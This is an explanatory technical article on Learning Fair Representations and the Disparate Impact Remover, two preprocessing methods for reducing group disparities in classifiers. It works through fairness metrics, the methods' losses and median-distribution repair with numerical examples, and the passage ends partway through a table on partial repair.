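# Learning Fair Representations and the Disparate Impact Remover: two ways of altering training data to reduce group disparities

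## What problem do the two methods address, and how is success measured?

Learning Fair Representations (LFR) and the Disparate Impact Remover (DIR) change the data from which a program learns to make decisions about people, so that its decisions differ less between groups such as women and men. LFR, from *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013), replaces each person's record with the probabilities of belonging to a few learned points, called prototypes. These are placed so that both groups spread over them in the same proportions. DIR, from *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014), shifts the values of each feature until the feature has the same distribution in every group, while keeping the order of people within each group.

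A classifier here is a program that sorts people into two classes, such as "hire" and "reject", after training on past cases with recorded outcomes. The recorded outcome is the case's label, and the facts about the person (age, education, postcode) are its features. The protected attribute, S, is the characteristic, such as sex or race, that defines the groups whose outcomes are compared.

### How disparities get into a classifier

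*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes an employment bureau that has kept records on job candidates for years and now wants to automate part of its matching. The bureau counts a match as successful if the company hired the applicant, but companies systematically favoured white men for senior board posts. Classifiers are usually trained to agree with the records, so one that reproduces this preference scores higher than one that drops it, even if nobody at the bureau intends to discriminate. Amazon had a similar problem with a recruitment tool that was biased against women. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) links that bias to the small number of women the company had hired before.

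Discrimination can also arise when the labels are accurate. Kamiran and Calders imagine a bank that wants to know whether a borrower's family could help with the mortgage after a job loss. The bank cannot observe this, but if family support correlates with ethnicity, then ethnicity improves its predictions. Using ethnicity is still illegal, even though the labels are true and the classifier is right on average. A classifier that departs from the records predicts worse at the bank, whereas at the bureau it may be closer to the truth about who can do the job.

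### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

A model trained without the column for sex or race can still produce group disparities, because the missing column can usually be inferred from other features. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls removing the column "fairness through unawareness" and dismisses it for this reason. Another feature that carries information about the protected attribute is called a proxy. An insurer that ignores race but sets prices by address and smoking habits may be using two proxies. Several columns can also act as a proxy together. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) cites an informal study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the stated preferences of his male friends on Facebook, so removing his own answer would have hidden very little. The paper adds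 that a proxy can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody has noticed that it is one.

How much deleting the protected attribute helps depends on the data. Kamiran and Calders measured this by training a decision tree (a classifier that asks a series of simple questions about the features) with and without the attribute, then comparing the gaps between the groups' rates of positive decisions. Two of their datasets, Adult and German Credit, are used throughout this literature. Adult holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with sex or sometimes race as the protected attribute. German Credit describes 1,000 bank customers, and the task is to classify them as good or bad credit risks, with age (often split at 25) or sex as the protected attribute.

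On Adult, deleting the sex column barely changed the gap, which was 16.48 percentage points with the column and 16.65 without it. Deletion reduced the gap from 11.09 to 9.32 points on German Credit and from 40.14 to 38.07 on a dataset of crime in US communities. The largest reduction was on a Dutch census dataset, where the gap fell by about half, from 34.91 to 17.92 points.

One could also delete the proxies. Kamiran and Calders tried this on the Adult dataset, removing the features most correlated with sex one after another. The gap shrank, but accuracy fell too, and almost all their other methods gave a better combination of the two. A proxy usually carries other information too. Marital status or working hours, for example, may indicate something about a person's sex and also something about their income, and deleting the column loses both. LFR and DIR try to remove the first kind of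 information and keep the second.

### Where to intervene, and why in the data

Group disparities can be reduced at three stages. Pre-processing changes the data before a classifier is trained. In-processing changes the training itself, for instance by adding a penalty for group disparities to the quantity that training minimizes. Post-processing adjusts a trained classifier's output without changing the classifier; Hardt and colleagues, for example, choose a different cut-off score for each group. The choice often depends on whether the user has access to the training data or the model. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) built the open-source toolkit AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) at IBM and describe it in a paper of that name. They advise pre-processing for those who may modify the training data, and post-processing for those who can only treat the model as a black box.

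Altered data can be used with any type of classifier. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, name this and simplicity as the main appeal of changing the data. But the original argument for it was about trust. Dwork and colleagues separate a trusted data owner from a "vendor" who wants to classify people and whom nobody needs to trust. Their example is an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, which a credit card company used to decide which card to offer. If the network sorts visitors fairly, the card company can use the segments to pursue profit however it likes.

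Zemel and colleagues adopted this division of labour. An impartial party builds the new representation of each person, and vendors may base their decisions only on that representation. Several vendors can use the same one for different purposes. Feldman and colleagues illustrate the division with an employer, Alice, and an inspector, Bob. Bob never sees Alice's algorithm, so she keeps her trade secrets. He checks whether he can predict the protected attribute from the remaining features, and if he cannot, he treats any algorithm that uses only those features as fair.

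Whoever alters the data does not control the downstream classifier, the model that someone later trains on it, so the protection has to hold for classifiers that do not exist yet. Whoever alters the data also needs to know each person's group to remove its traces. Waller and colleagues note a standing complaint that pre-processing is intrusive because it changes the dataset.

### Gaps in selection rates

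Suppose an employer selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. The statistical parity difference is the positive decision rate of the disadvantaged group minus that of the advantaged group:

0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20

Zero would be parity. The disparate impact ratio divides the same two rates:

0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6

A ratio of 1 means parity. The name comes from a US legal doctrine on practices that look neutral but have very different results for different groups. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. This employer would have to select at least 40 women to meet this threshold.

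The ratio and the difference can rank gaps differently. An employer who hires 3 of 100 women and 5 of 100 men has a ratio of 0.6 but a difference of only −0.02. One who hires 80 of 100 women and all 100 men has a larger difference, −0.20, but a ratio of 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths rule. The sign of the difference also varies between papers. Kamiran and Calders subtract in the opposite order, and Zemel and colleagues use the absolute value.

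Both measures also apply to the labels in a dataset, before any classifier exists. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive. For the Adult dataset, Oldfield and colleagues report a difference of −0.195 and a ratio of 0.36 between women and men, which correspond to base rates of roughly 11 percent for women and 30 percent for men.

### Gaps in errors

Equal selection rates can hide bad treatment. For example, an employer could select qualified men and random women at the same rate. Dwork and colleagues describe a vendor deliberately picking unqualified members of a group to give it a bad track record. Hardt and colleagues point out that poor selection within a group can be unintentional, when there is little training data on that group. They also object that if base rates differ between groups, requiring equal selection rates rules out even a perfectly accurate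 classifier.

They proposed to compare error rates instead. To see how that works, one needs to know who was qualified. Say that 40 of the women and 50 of the men were, and that the employer's decisions came out like this:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 24 | 40 |
| Qualified and rejected | 16 | 10 |
| Unqualified and selected | 6 | 10 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 54 | 40 |

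The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the employer selects, which is 0.60 for women (24 of 40) and 0.80 for men (40 of 50). Equal opportunity requires these two rates to be the same, so this employer fails by 0.20. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom the employer selects, which is 0.10 for women (6 of 60) and 0.20 for men (10 of 50). Equalized odds requires both the true and false positive rates to match across groups. Benchmarks often report the average odds difference, which is the average of the two gaps. Subtracting the men's rates from the women's gives −0.15 here.

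A well-known dispute over errors of this sort concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Waller and colleagues cite an analysis that found it wrongly flagged black defendants as future reoffenders more often than white ones. The COMPAS dataset contains the criminal histories and demographic details of 7,214 defendants, and the task is to predict reoffending within two years, usually with race as the protected attribute. Bellamy and colleagues treat "did not reoffend" as the positive label, so wrongly flagging a defendant lowers the group's true positive rate. Adult, German Credit and COMPAS are the field's main test datasets. Of the 33 methods surveyed by Waller and colleagues, 32 were tested on Adult, 15 on German Credit and 9 on COMPAS.

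The weakness of equal opportunity and equalized odds is that they treat the label as correct. At the employment bureau, the label records whether a company hired the person, so a classifier could satisfy equalized odds perfectly by copying every past decision. Statistical parity does not use the label, so it avoids this problem, but it also ignores any real differences between groups. The appropriate measure therefore depends on how far one trusts the labels, which cannot be determined from the dataset alone. LFR and DIR both aim at parity in decision rates. Later studies that score them on equal opportunity are measuring something the two methods were not designed to achieve, though a buyer may reasonably care about it.

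### Accuracy and the balanced error rate

A classifier can remove the gap between groups by rejecting everybody, so every test also reports how well the classifier predicts. Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, which is 158 of 200, or 79 percent, in the table above. Accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. Only about 24 percent of the people in Adult earn more than $50,000, so a classifier that answers "no" for everyone is right 76 percent of the time.

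The balanced error rate (BER) corrects for this by averaging the error rates in the two classes, so that each class counts equally. The classifier that always predicts "no" gets every high earner wrong and every low earner right, for a BER of 0.5, which is chance level. The employer in the example missed 26 of 90 qualified people and accepted 16 of 110 unqualified ones, for a BER of about 0.22. Some studies report balanced accuracy, which is 1 minus the BER.

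Feldman and colleagues also use BER to measure how well someone can guess the protected attribute, and here a higher error is better. A person who knows only the employer's decisions, and guesses "man" for everyone selected and "woman" for everyone rejected, is wrong about 50 of the 100 men and 30 of the 100 women. That is a BER of 0.40, which is better than chance. If the selection rates had been equal, the same guessing rule would have had a BER of exactly 0.5.

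### Similar people, similar treatment

All the measures so far compare groups. Individual fairness is the demand that similar people receive similar treatment. Dwork and colleagues make it precise with a distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y, which says how different they are for the task at hand, and a classifier M that gives each person a probability of each outcome. The condition is

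D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. With a yes-or-no decision and the simplest choice of D, two applicants at distance 0.1 may differ by at most 0.1 in their chance of a "yes".

The difficulty is obtaining the distance metric d. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it, and they concede that justifying the assumption that it is available is among the most challenging parts of their framework. They also prove that this kind of individual fairness produces parity between two groups only if the groups are close together under d. When the groups are far apart, achieving either individual fairness or group parity requires giving up some of the other.

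Zemel and colleagues use a cruder measure, called consistency, that needs no regulator. It compares the decision on each person with the average decision on that person's nearest neighbours in the data, averages the absolute differences over everyone, and subtracts the result from 1. A score of 1 means that neighbours always get the same decision. A classifier that rejects everyone also scores 1, so the score is of little use without a measure of accuracy.

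### Reweighing, the baseline

Much of the later evidence compares LFR and DIR with a simpler pre-processing method, reweighing. It leaves features and labels as they are and gives each training example a weight that depends only on its group s and label y:

W(s, y) = P(S = s) × P(Y = y) / P(S = s and Y = y)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In an example from Kamiran and Calders, companies accepted four of five male applicants and two of five female applicants. Half the applicants are women and 60 percent were accepted, which is the positive label, so under independence 30 percent of applicants would be accepted women. The actual figure is 20 percent, so each accepted woman gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5. The other weights are 0.67 for a rejected woman, 0.75 for an accepted man and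 2 for the one rejected man. With these weights, both groups have an acceptance rate of 60 percent.

Reweighing achieves exact parity in the weighted training data, but the features still contain all the proxies, so a classifier trained with the weights is not guaranteed to select women and men at equal rates. Reweighing is still a serious alternative to LFR and DIR because it requires only four counts and a division, has no settings to tune, and leaves each person's recorded data unchanged. LFR and DIR alter the features themselves, which is justified only if it brings some added benefit.

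## How does Learning Fair Representations change the data?

LFR builds on *Fairness Through Awareness*, the paper that defined individual fairness. Dwork, Pitassi and Zemel worked on both. The earlier paper describes what a fair mapping from people to outcomes should look like, and LFR is a way to learn such a mapping from data.

### What the earlier framework left open

Dwork and colleagues set up fair classification as an optimization problem. The vendor states what it would lose by giving each outcome to each person. A computer then searches for the outcome probabilities that minimize the vendor's average loss while meeting the individual fairness condition for every pair of people. With the usual measures of distance between two sets of probabilities, this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The protection also extends to any later decision that depends only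 on those outcomes.

Zemel and colleagues saw two obstacles to using this approach. First, someone has to supply the distance d, which must specify how similar each pair of people is, and a dataset of 1,000 people has 499,500 pairs. In their view, this largely replaces the problem of fair classification with the problem of finding a fair distance. Second, the solution is in effect a table with one row of probabilities for each person in the dataset, so someone who applies next week has no row. Dwork and colleagues mention this as an additional challenge when the data are only a sample, but their linear program has no procedure for it.

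LFR replaces the table with a formula that accepts any record, including ones not in the training data. It also learns how much each feature should count in the distance.

### Assigning people to prototypes

Each person's record x is a list of numbers, one per feature. LFR places K prototypes, v₁ to v_K, in the same space, so a prototype has a value for every feature and looks like a record, although it need not match any real person. The probability of assigning a person to prototype k depends on how close the two are:

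P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ))

Z is the prototype the person is assigned to. The exponential turns each distance into a positive number that shrinks as the distance grows, and dividing by the total makes the K numbers add up to 1. This formula is called the softmax.

Suppose there is a single feature, the prototypes are at 0 and 2, and a woman's value is 0.5. Her distances from the prototypes are 0.5 and 1.5. The exponentials of the negative distances are exp(−0.5) = 0.607 and exp(−1.5) = 0.223, which add up to 0.830. Her probabilities are 0.607 / 0.830 = 0.73 for the prototype at 0 and 0.223 / 0.830 = 0.27 for the prototype at 2.

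Dwork and colleagues had already used nearly the same formula, which they took from privacy research, to assign people to one another instead of to prototypes. The formula is attractive because it gives similar probabilities to people with similar records. With the plain distance used here, two people who are 0.1 apart have probabilities that differ by a factor of at most exp(0.2), or about 1.22, for every prototype. LFR relies on this smoothness for individual fairness and has no separate term for it. A later prototype method, *iFair* (2018), keeps the soft assignment but adds an explicit penalty for changing the distances between people.

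### The three terms

LFR positions the prototypes by minimizing a weighted sum of three losses, each of which measures a different kind of failure.

The parity term, L_z, compares the groups. For each prototype, LFR averages the assignment probability over everyone in the protected group, M⁺_k, and over everyone else, M⁻_k. It then adds up the absolute differences:

L_z = Σ_k | M⁺_k − M⁻_k |

Suppose the data contain only the woman at 0.5 and a man at 1.5. His probabilities are the reverse of hers, 0.27 and 0.73, so L_z = 0.46 + 0.46 = 0.92. L_z reaches its maximum of 2 when the groups share no prototype.

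The reconstruction term, L_x, measures how much of the original record is lost. LFR rebuilds each record as an average of the prototypes, weighted by the person's probabilities, and adds up the squared errors:

x̂ₙ = Σ_k Mₙₖ v_k  and  L_x = Σₙ (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²

Here Mₙₖ is the probability of assigning person n to prototype k. The woman's rebuilt value is 0.73 × 0 + 0.27 × 2 = 0.54, which is close to her true value of 0.5.

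For the prediction term, L_y, every prototype has a score w_k between 0 and 1, which LFR learns along with the prototype's position. The score is the predicted chance of a positive label for someone who belongs entirely to that prototype. A person's prediction is again a weighted average:

ŷₙ = Σ_k Mₙₖ w_k  and  L_y = Σₙ [ −yₙ log ŷₙ − (1 − yₙ) log(1 − ŷₙ) ]

If the prototypes have scores of 0.2 and 0.9, the prediction for the woman is 0.73 × 0.2 + 0.27 × 0.9 = 0.39. The loss is the cross-entropy, a standard measure that is high for confident mistakes. Here it is 0.49 if her true label is negative and 0.95 if it is positive. A prediction of 0.01 for someone with a positive label would give a loss of 4.6.

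The full objective is

L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y

where the user chooses the three weights A. The parity term applies to the assignments, even though the stated aim is fair decisions. Zemel and colleagues explain this by the division of labour between the impartial party and the vendor: the impartial party controls only the representation, so that is where it must enforce parity. The prediction term fits this division less neatly. To compute it, the impartial party needs labels for a particular task, and the prototypes it produces suit that task better than others.

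### Why equal assignments give equal predictions

If L_z is zero, the two groups also have the same average prediction. The proof takes one step. The average prediction for the protected group is

(average of ŷₙ) = (average of Σ_k Mₙₖ w_k) = Σ_k M⁺_k w_k

because the scores w_k are the same for everyone and can come out of the average. The same calculation for the other group gives Σ_k M⁻_k w_k. When M⁺_k = M⁻_k for every prototype, the two sums are identical.

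Usually L_z is small but not zero, and a similar calculation shows that the gap between the average predictions is then at most half of L_z times the difference between the highest and lowest prototype scores. For the woman and the man above, this bound is 0.46 × 0.7 = 0.32, which equals the difference between their predictions, 0.39 and 0.71.

The proof works only because the prediction is linear in the assignment probabilities, meaning that it multiplies each probability by a fixed number and adds the results. A yes-or-no decision is not linear, so the proof does not cover it. Suppose there are two prototypes with scores 0 and 1, so that a person's prediction equals their probability of being assigned to the second. That probability is 0.4 for every woman, 0.7 for half the men and 0.1 for the other half. Both groups average 0.4, so L_z is zero and the average predictions are equal. But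 an employer who selects everyone with a prediction above 0.5 selects half the men and no women.

So LFR's own predictions can violate parity once someone applies a cut-off to them. Equal average scores would give equal selection rates if the employer selected each person at random with a probability equal to their score, such as 40% for a score of 0.4, but few employers would want to do that. If a vendor trains a more flexible model on the probabilities, its predictions can also violate parity. Even logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, falls outside the proof because it passes its weighted sum through an S-shaped curve.

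Training also may not bring L_z close to zero, since L_z is only one of three terms in a sum, and a small value on the training data may not stay small for new applicants. For reasons like these, Agarwal and Deshpande (2022) class LFR as a heuristic with no provable guarantee of accuracy or fairness in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*. The bound above is still useful to someone who measures L_z on fresh data and uses a linear predictor without a cut-off.

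### Learning which features matter

The plain distance treats all features alike. In its final form, LFR uses a squared distance with a learned weight αᵢ for each feature i:

d(x, v_k) = Σᵢ αᵢ (xᵢ − v_kᵢ)²

In the one-feature example, a weight of 1 gives the woman squared distances of 0.25 and 2.25 from the prototypes, and her probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12. A weight of 0.5 happens to give the same 0.73 and 0.27 as before. With a weight of 0, the feature has no effect, and both probabilities are 0.5. LFR can therefore give less weight to a feature that mostly separates the groups and more to the others.

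This learned distance is the "restricted form of a distance function" that Zemel and colleagues set out to learn, but it only partly fills the gap in the earlier framework. Dwork and colleagues wanted a distance that expresses who deserves similar treatment and is open to public debate. LFR instead chooses weights that lower its objective, which includes agreement with the recorded labels. If past employers discriminated, the learned distance may reflect that. Squaring also weakens the guarantee of similar treatment. Small changes in a record still cause small changes in the probabilities, but how small now depends on the feature weights and on how far apart the prototypes are.

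Zemel and colleagues also learn separate feature weights for each group, α⁺ for the protected group and α⁻ for everyone else, to handle cases where the same quality means different things in different groups. For example, high grades in economics may predict success at university in one community, while excellence in sports may be a better predictor in another. On the Adult dataset, the feature whose weights differed most between the sexes was "never married", which counted for more among women.

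A drawback of group-specific weights is that computing anyone's probabilities in LFR requires knowing their group, for new applicants as well as for the training data. Two people with identical records can also get different predictions. If the weight is 0.5 for women and 1 for men, a woman with the value 0.5 gets a prediction of 0.39, while a man with the same value gets 0.28. This is hard to reconcile with individual fairness unless one accepts that the same value means something different for each of them.

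Not every implementation includes this part. FairDiverse, a toolkit with a version of LFR for search, fits only the prototypes and their scores. AIF360 also lists only these as learned quantities in its current version. If the distance is the same for everyone, the formula doesn't require group membership at decision time, as long as the record leaves it out.

### Fitting the model

LFR fits the prototypes, scores and feature weights together using L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that starts from an initial guess and repeatedly moves all the parameters in a direction that lowers the objective. L-BFGS uses its most recent steps to estimate how the slope is changing, so it can take better steps than an algorithm that uses only the current slope. In FairDiverse, the initial guess is random, each prototype score must stay between 0 and 1, and the prototypes can move anywhere. With 18 features and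 10 prototypes, there are 180 coordinates and 10 scores to fit.

The objective has many local minima, if only because swapping two prototypes along with their scores leaves its value unchanged. Some minima are lower than others, and L-BFGS stops at whichever one it reaches, so two random starts can produce different representations of the same people.

A demonstration notebook for AIF360, *demo lfr.ipynb*, prints the three losses while it fits LFR to Adult, with sex as the protected attribute. It uses 10 prototypes and weights of A_x = 0.1, A_y = 1 and A_z = 2:

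| Step | Reconstruction L_x | Prediction L_y | Parity L_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.53 | 0.82 | 0.010 |
| 500 | 2.52 | 0.55 | 0.009 |
| 2,250 | 1.79 | 0.46 | 0.020 |
| 4,250 | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.009 |

A model that gives everyone in Adult the same 24 percent chance of a high income, which is the base rate, has a prediction loss of about 0.55. After 500 steps, LFR predicted no better than that model. Parity was easy to maintain at that point because the prototypes barely distinguished anyone. When the prototypes began to separate high earners from low earners, the parity loss doubled. Over the next 2,000 steps, the parity loss came back down and the prediction loss fell slightly.

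### What each weight does

Only the proportions between A_x, A_y and A_z matter, since doubling all three leaves the best solution unchanged. Zemel and colleagues fixed A_x at 0.01, tried 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 for A_y, and tried the same values plus 0 for A_z. They chose among the 30 combinations by accuracy and group disparity on data held back from training.

A weight is hard to interpret without knowing how the software scales the losses. The formulas in the original paper sum the reconstruction and prediction losses over people, but the parity term compares averages. With 30,000 people and an average prediction loss of 0.45, L_y would be 13,500, while a parity term with a weight of 10 could contribute at most 20. Ren and MacKay (2019), in *CSC 411 Lecture 23*, avoid this by averaging the first two losses over people, and the values in the AIF360 notebook are clearly averages too. The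 original experiments probably also used averages, because otherwise even the largest parity weight would have had almost no effect. Ren and MacKay also divide L_z by the number of prototypes, so with 10 prototypes their parity weight has to be ten times as large to have the same effect.

Raising A_x spreads the prototypes out to cover the data. The representation then keeps more information that could help with other tasks, but some of that information is about the protected attribute. With only the A_x and A_y terms, LFR is a form of soft clustering that also predicts the label.

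Raising A_y makes the prototypes sort people by the label, which improves accuracy on that task but preserves less of the other information in the record. Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) warn that judging methods of this family on a single task rewards keeping only the information that task needs. In extreme cases, the representation shrinks to a single yes-or-no value, which a second vendor can't use to answer a different question.

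Raising A_z brings the two groups' average assignments closer together. Ideally, LFR does this by ignoring the features that separate the groups. Suppose the records of the woman and the man also included a test score, and scores had the same distribution among women and men. Two prototypes that differed only in test score would then give both groups the same average assignments, while still distinguishing high scorers from low scorers.

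If there is no such feature, the only way to reach parity may be to stop telling people apart. With just the one feature, LFR could move both prototypes to 1. The woman and the man would then each have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and L_z would be zero. Both would also have the same rebuilt value, 1, and the same prediction, 0.55. Whether this collapse lowers the objective depends on the parity weight. Say that the woman's true label is negative and the man's positive, the prototype scores stay at 0.2 and 0.9, A_x is 0.01 and A_y is 1. The losses work out as follows:

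| Prototypes at | L_x | L_y | L_z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0.003 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.83 + 0.92 A_z |
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0 | 1.40 |

Once A_z exceeds about 0.62, the collapsed arrangement has the lower total. With more people and prototypes, collapse can also happen in other ways, for example if all the feature weights fall to zero or if everyone is mapped to one prototype.

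Dwork and colleagues had already shown this in theory. In their example, nearly all members of a minority have low credit scores, and a lender has a good loan offer and a bad one. Requiring both parity between the groups and similar treatment of similar people leaves only trivial solutions, such as showing everyone the two offers in the same fixed proportions. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) describes the extreme case of a representation that assigns people at random, which satisfies parity perfectly but is useless to whoever receives it. A low parity loss is therefore informative only alongside the other two losses.

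Zemel and colleagues also tried using 10, 20 and 30 prototypes, and found that more prototypes improved accuracy but made the results less fair. More prototypes can describe people in finer detail, including details that differ between the groups. Even 30 prototypes give only a coarse description, however, and Ren and MacKay call a discrete representation based on prototypes very limiting.

### Three things a user can pass on

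After fitting, the impartial party applies the formula to the training data and to every new applicant. It can then give the vendor a sampled prototype, the vector of probabilities, or a reconstructed record with a new label. These differ in how much they reveal and in how far the parity proof covers what the vendor does next. For the woman at 0.5, they look like this:

| What the vendor receives | The woman's data | If L_z is zero, group averages are equal for |
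|---|---|---|
| A sampled prototype | The prototype at 0 (73% chance) or at 2 (27% chance) | The decisions of any classifier |
| The vector of probabilities | 0.73 and 0.27 | Linear predictions |
| Reconstructed features and a new label | Feature 0.54, label "no" | Linear predictions from the features, but not the labels |

To sample a prototype, the impartial party draws one at random according to the person's probabilities and gives the vendor only its number. The vendor can then treat two people differently only if they drew different prototypes. When L_z is zero, both groups draw each prototype equally often, so the number gives no information about a person's group, and any classifier that uses only the number selects both groups at the same rate. Zemel and colleagues argue that a small L_z removes information about group membership, but their argument covers only the drawn prototype,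 not whether the full vector still reveals the group.

The drawback of sampling is that the result depends on chance. The woman at 0.5 is assigned the more distant prototype about one time in four, and another woman with the same record may get a different decision. Agarwal and Deshpande point out that randomized decisions can be inconsistent even for the same person if someone repeats the procedure. Repeated draws would also weaken the protection, because a vendor who saw enough of them could estimate the person's full vector of probabilities.

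Using the vector of probabilities avoids the randomness of a single draw. Zemel and colleagues trained a linear predictor on this vector to test whether a representation built for predicting income could also predict age. The vector contains more information than a single draw, which helps accuracy but also gives a nonlinear classifier more to exploit. There are unlimited possible vectors, so almost everyone can have a different one. In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) contrast this with their own method, which places each person with certainty in one of a fixed number of cells.

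The reconstructed record, x̂, has the same columns as the original data, so a vendor can use it with existing software. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) recommends keeping the original columns because people can interpret the altered data using what they already know about the subject. But every reconstructed record is a weighted average of the same K prototypes, so a column that records whether someone is married may contain 0.3.

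The new labels are a bigger change. In an older interface of AIF360, LFR replaces the dataset's labels with its own predictions, using a cut-off of 0.5 by default. The woman's prediction is 0.39, so her new label is "no" even if her recorded label was "yes". A classifier trained on these labels learns to imitate LFR's decisions instead of predicting what happened to people. Because of the cut-off, the two groups can also receive different shares of positive labels even when the assignments have perfect parity. *Provably Fair Representations* leaves the labels unmodified so that the vendor still has a reason to predict the real outcomes accurately. The current version of AIF360 returns the transformed features separately from the predictions. According to its documentation, LFR can also be used as a classifier itself, in which case it is no longer a pre-processing method.

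## How does the Disparate Impact Remover change the data?

DIR replaces a person's value on a feature with one that depends on the person's rank within their own group. If a man scored higher than 90 percent of men on a test, his new score is the 90th percentile of a distribution shared by men and women. To compute the new values, DIR uses only each group's sorted values for that feature. Unlike Learning Fair Representations, it has no prototypes and doesn't iteratively minimize a loss.

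### From rank to repaired value

The procedure uses two functions for each group s. The distribution function F_s(y) is the share of the group with a value of y or less, which gives a person's rank as a number between 0 and 1. The quantile function F_s⁻¹(u) does the reverse and gives the value at rank u. If A is the shared distribution, the repaired value is

ȳ = F_A⁻¹(F_s(y))

So DIR looks up the person's rank in their own group and then reads off the value at that rank in A. Feldman and colleagues call A the "median" distribution because they build it by taking the median across groups at every rank:

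F_A⁻¹(u) = median over all groups s of F_s⁻¹(u)

Suppose three groups have scores of 500, 520 and 600 at rank 0.9. The median is 520, so everyone at rank 0.9 in their group gets a score of 520.

After this repair, the feature has the same distribution in every group. Any classifier that uses only this feature therefore selects every group at the same rate, because any range of scores it accepts contains the same share of each group. This guarantee is stronger than LFR's, which is proved only for linear predictions from its vector of probabilities. But DIR repairs each feature separately, so the guarantee may not hold for a classifier that combines several features.

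### Why the median

Any shared distribution would produce parity, including one that gives everybody the same score. Feldman and colleagues want the one that changes the data least, and they measure change by the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far. For a single numerical feature, the cheapest plan moves the lowest values to the lowest, the next lowest to the next lowest, and so on. The distance is therefore the average gap between values at the same rank:

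d(P, Q) = ∫₀¹ | F_P⁻¹(u) − F_Q⁻¹(u) | du

Because the distance is an average over ranks, one can minimize the total distance from A to the groups one rank at a time. At each rank, the best value for A is the median of the groups' values, because the median has the smallest total absolute distance to them. In the example with 500, 520 and 600, the median, 520, gives a total of 20 + 0 + 80 = 100, whereas the mean, 540, gives 40 + 20 + 60 = 120. No group's values decrease from one rank to the next, so the medians don't either, and together they form a valid distribution.

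With two groups, the median is not always unique. If the values at some rank are 500 and 750, every number between them is a total distance of 250 from the two. *Wasserstein medians* (2023), a mathematical study of such distributions, defines a lower and an upper median and gives a condition under which the median is unique. DIR follows the usual convention of taking the midpoint, here 625, which divides the change equally between the groups.

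The midpoint is also the mean of the two values. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) describes the shared distribution as the mean of the groups' quantile functions. The mean minimizes the total squared distance instead of the total distance. With three or more groups, the mean and the median can differ, because a group with extreme values shifts the mean towards those values but may not change the median.

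The total in Feldman and colleagues' definition gives each group equal weight, whatever its size. Weighting the groups by their number of members would instead minimize the total change to people's scores. With two groups of unequal size, the best choice at every rank would then be the larger group's own value, so only the smaller group's data would change.

In a full repair, the repaired value depends only on a person's rank within their group, so any two shared distributions without ties carry the same information. A decision tree, which only compares values with cut-offs, could make the same decisions with either. The choice of distribution therefore matters less than del Barrio and colleagues suggest when they say that the shared distribution should preserve as much information as possible about the original values, or accuracy will suffer. The choice matters more for classifiers that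 use the size of a number, such as logistic regression, and for people who want to recognize the data afterwards.

### The test score example

Feldman and colleagues illustrate the repair with invented scores on the SAT, a US university admissions test. Women's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's follow one with a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. On a bell curve, the value at any rank is the mean plus some number z of standard deviations, where z depends only on the rank. The midpoint between the two groups is therefore

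½ (550 + 100z) + ½ (400 + 50z) = 475 + 75z

This is another bell curve, with a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75.

A man who scored 500 and a woman who scored 750 are each two standard deviations above the mean for their group. They have the same rank, so both get 475 + 2 × 75 = 625. The paper calls this rank the 95th percentile, but it is about the 97.7th. At the actual 95th percentile, the man's score would be about 482, the woman's about 714 and the repaired score about 598.

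On average, women lose 75 points and men gain 75. The repair also changes the gaps between people in the same group. Two men who were 10 points apart are now 15 apart, because the shared distribution is wider than the men's, while two women who were 10 points apart are now 7.5 apart.

### Partial repair

A full repair is likely to make a classifier less accurate, so Feldman and colleagues also let the user stop partway. The repair level, λ, runs from 0 (no repair) to 1 (full repair). They propose two versions of partial repair, which differ in what "partway" means.

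Geometric repair moves each value a fraction λ of the distance to its fully repaired value:

ȳ = (1 − λ) y + λ F_A⁻¹(F_s(y))

At λ = 0.5, each score moves halfway to 625. The man's rises from 500 to 562.5 and the woman's falls from 750 to 687.5, so the gap between them shrinks from 250 points to 125. Feldman and colleagues prove that this version moves each group's whole distribution exactly the fraction λ of its earth mover's distance to the shared distribution. It also preserves rank within each group. If one woman scored higher than another before the repair, she still does afterwards, because both her original score and her fully repaired score are higher.

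The gap in scores closes in proportion to λ, but the gap in selection rates need not. Suppose an employer in this example accepts everyone with a score above 550 and keeps that cut-off whatever the repair level. The disparate impact ratio here is the men's rate divided by the women's, since men are the disadvantaged group:

| λ | The man | The woman | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
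| 0 | 500 | 750 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 562.5 | 687.5 | 3.6% | 33% | 0.11 |
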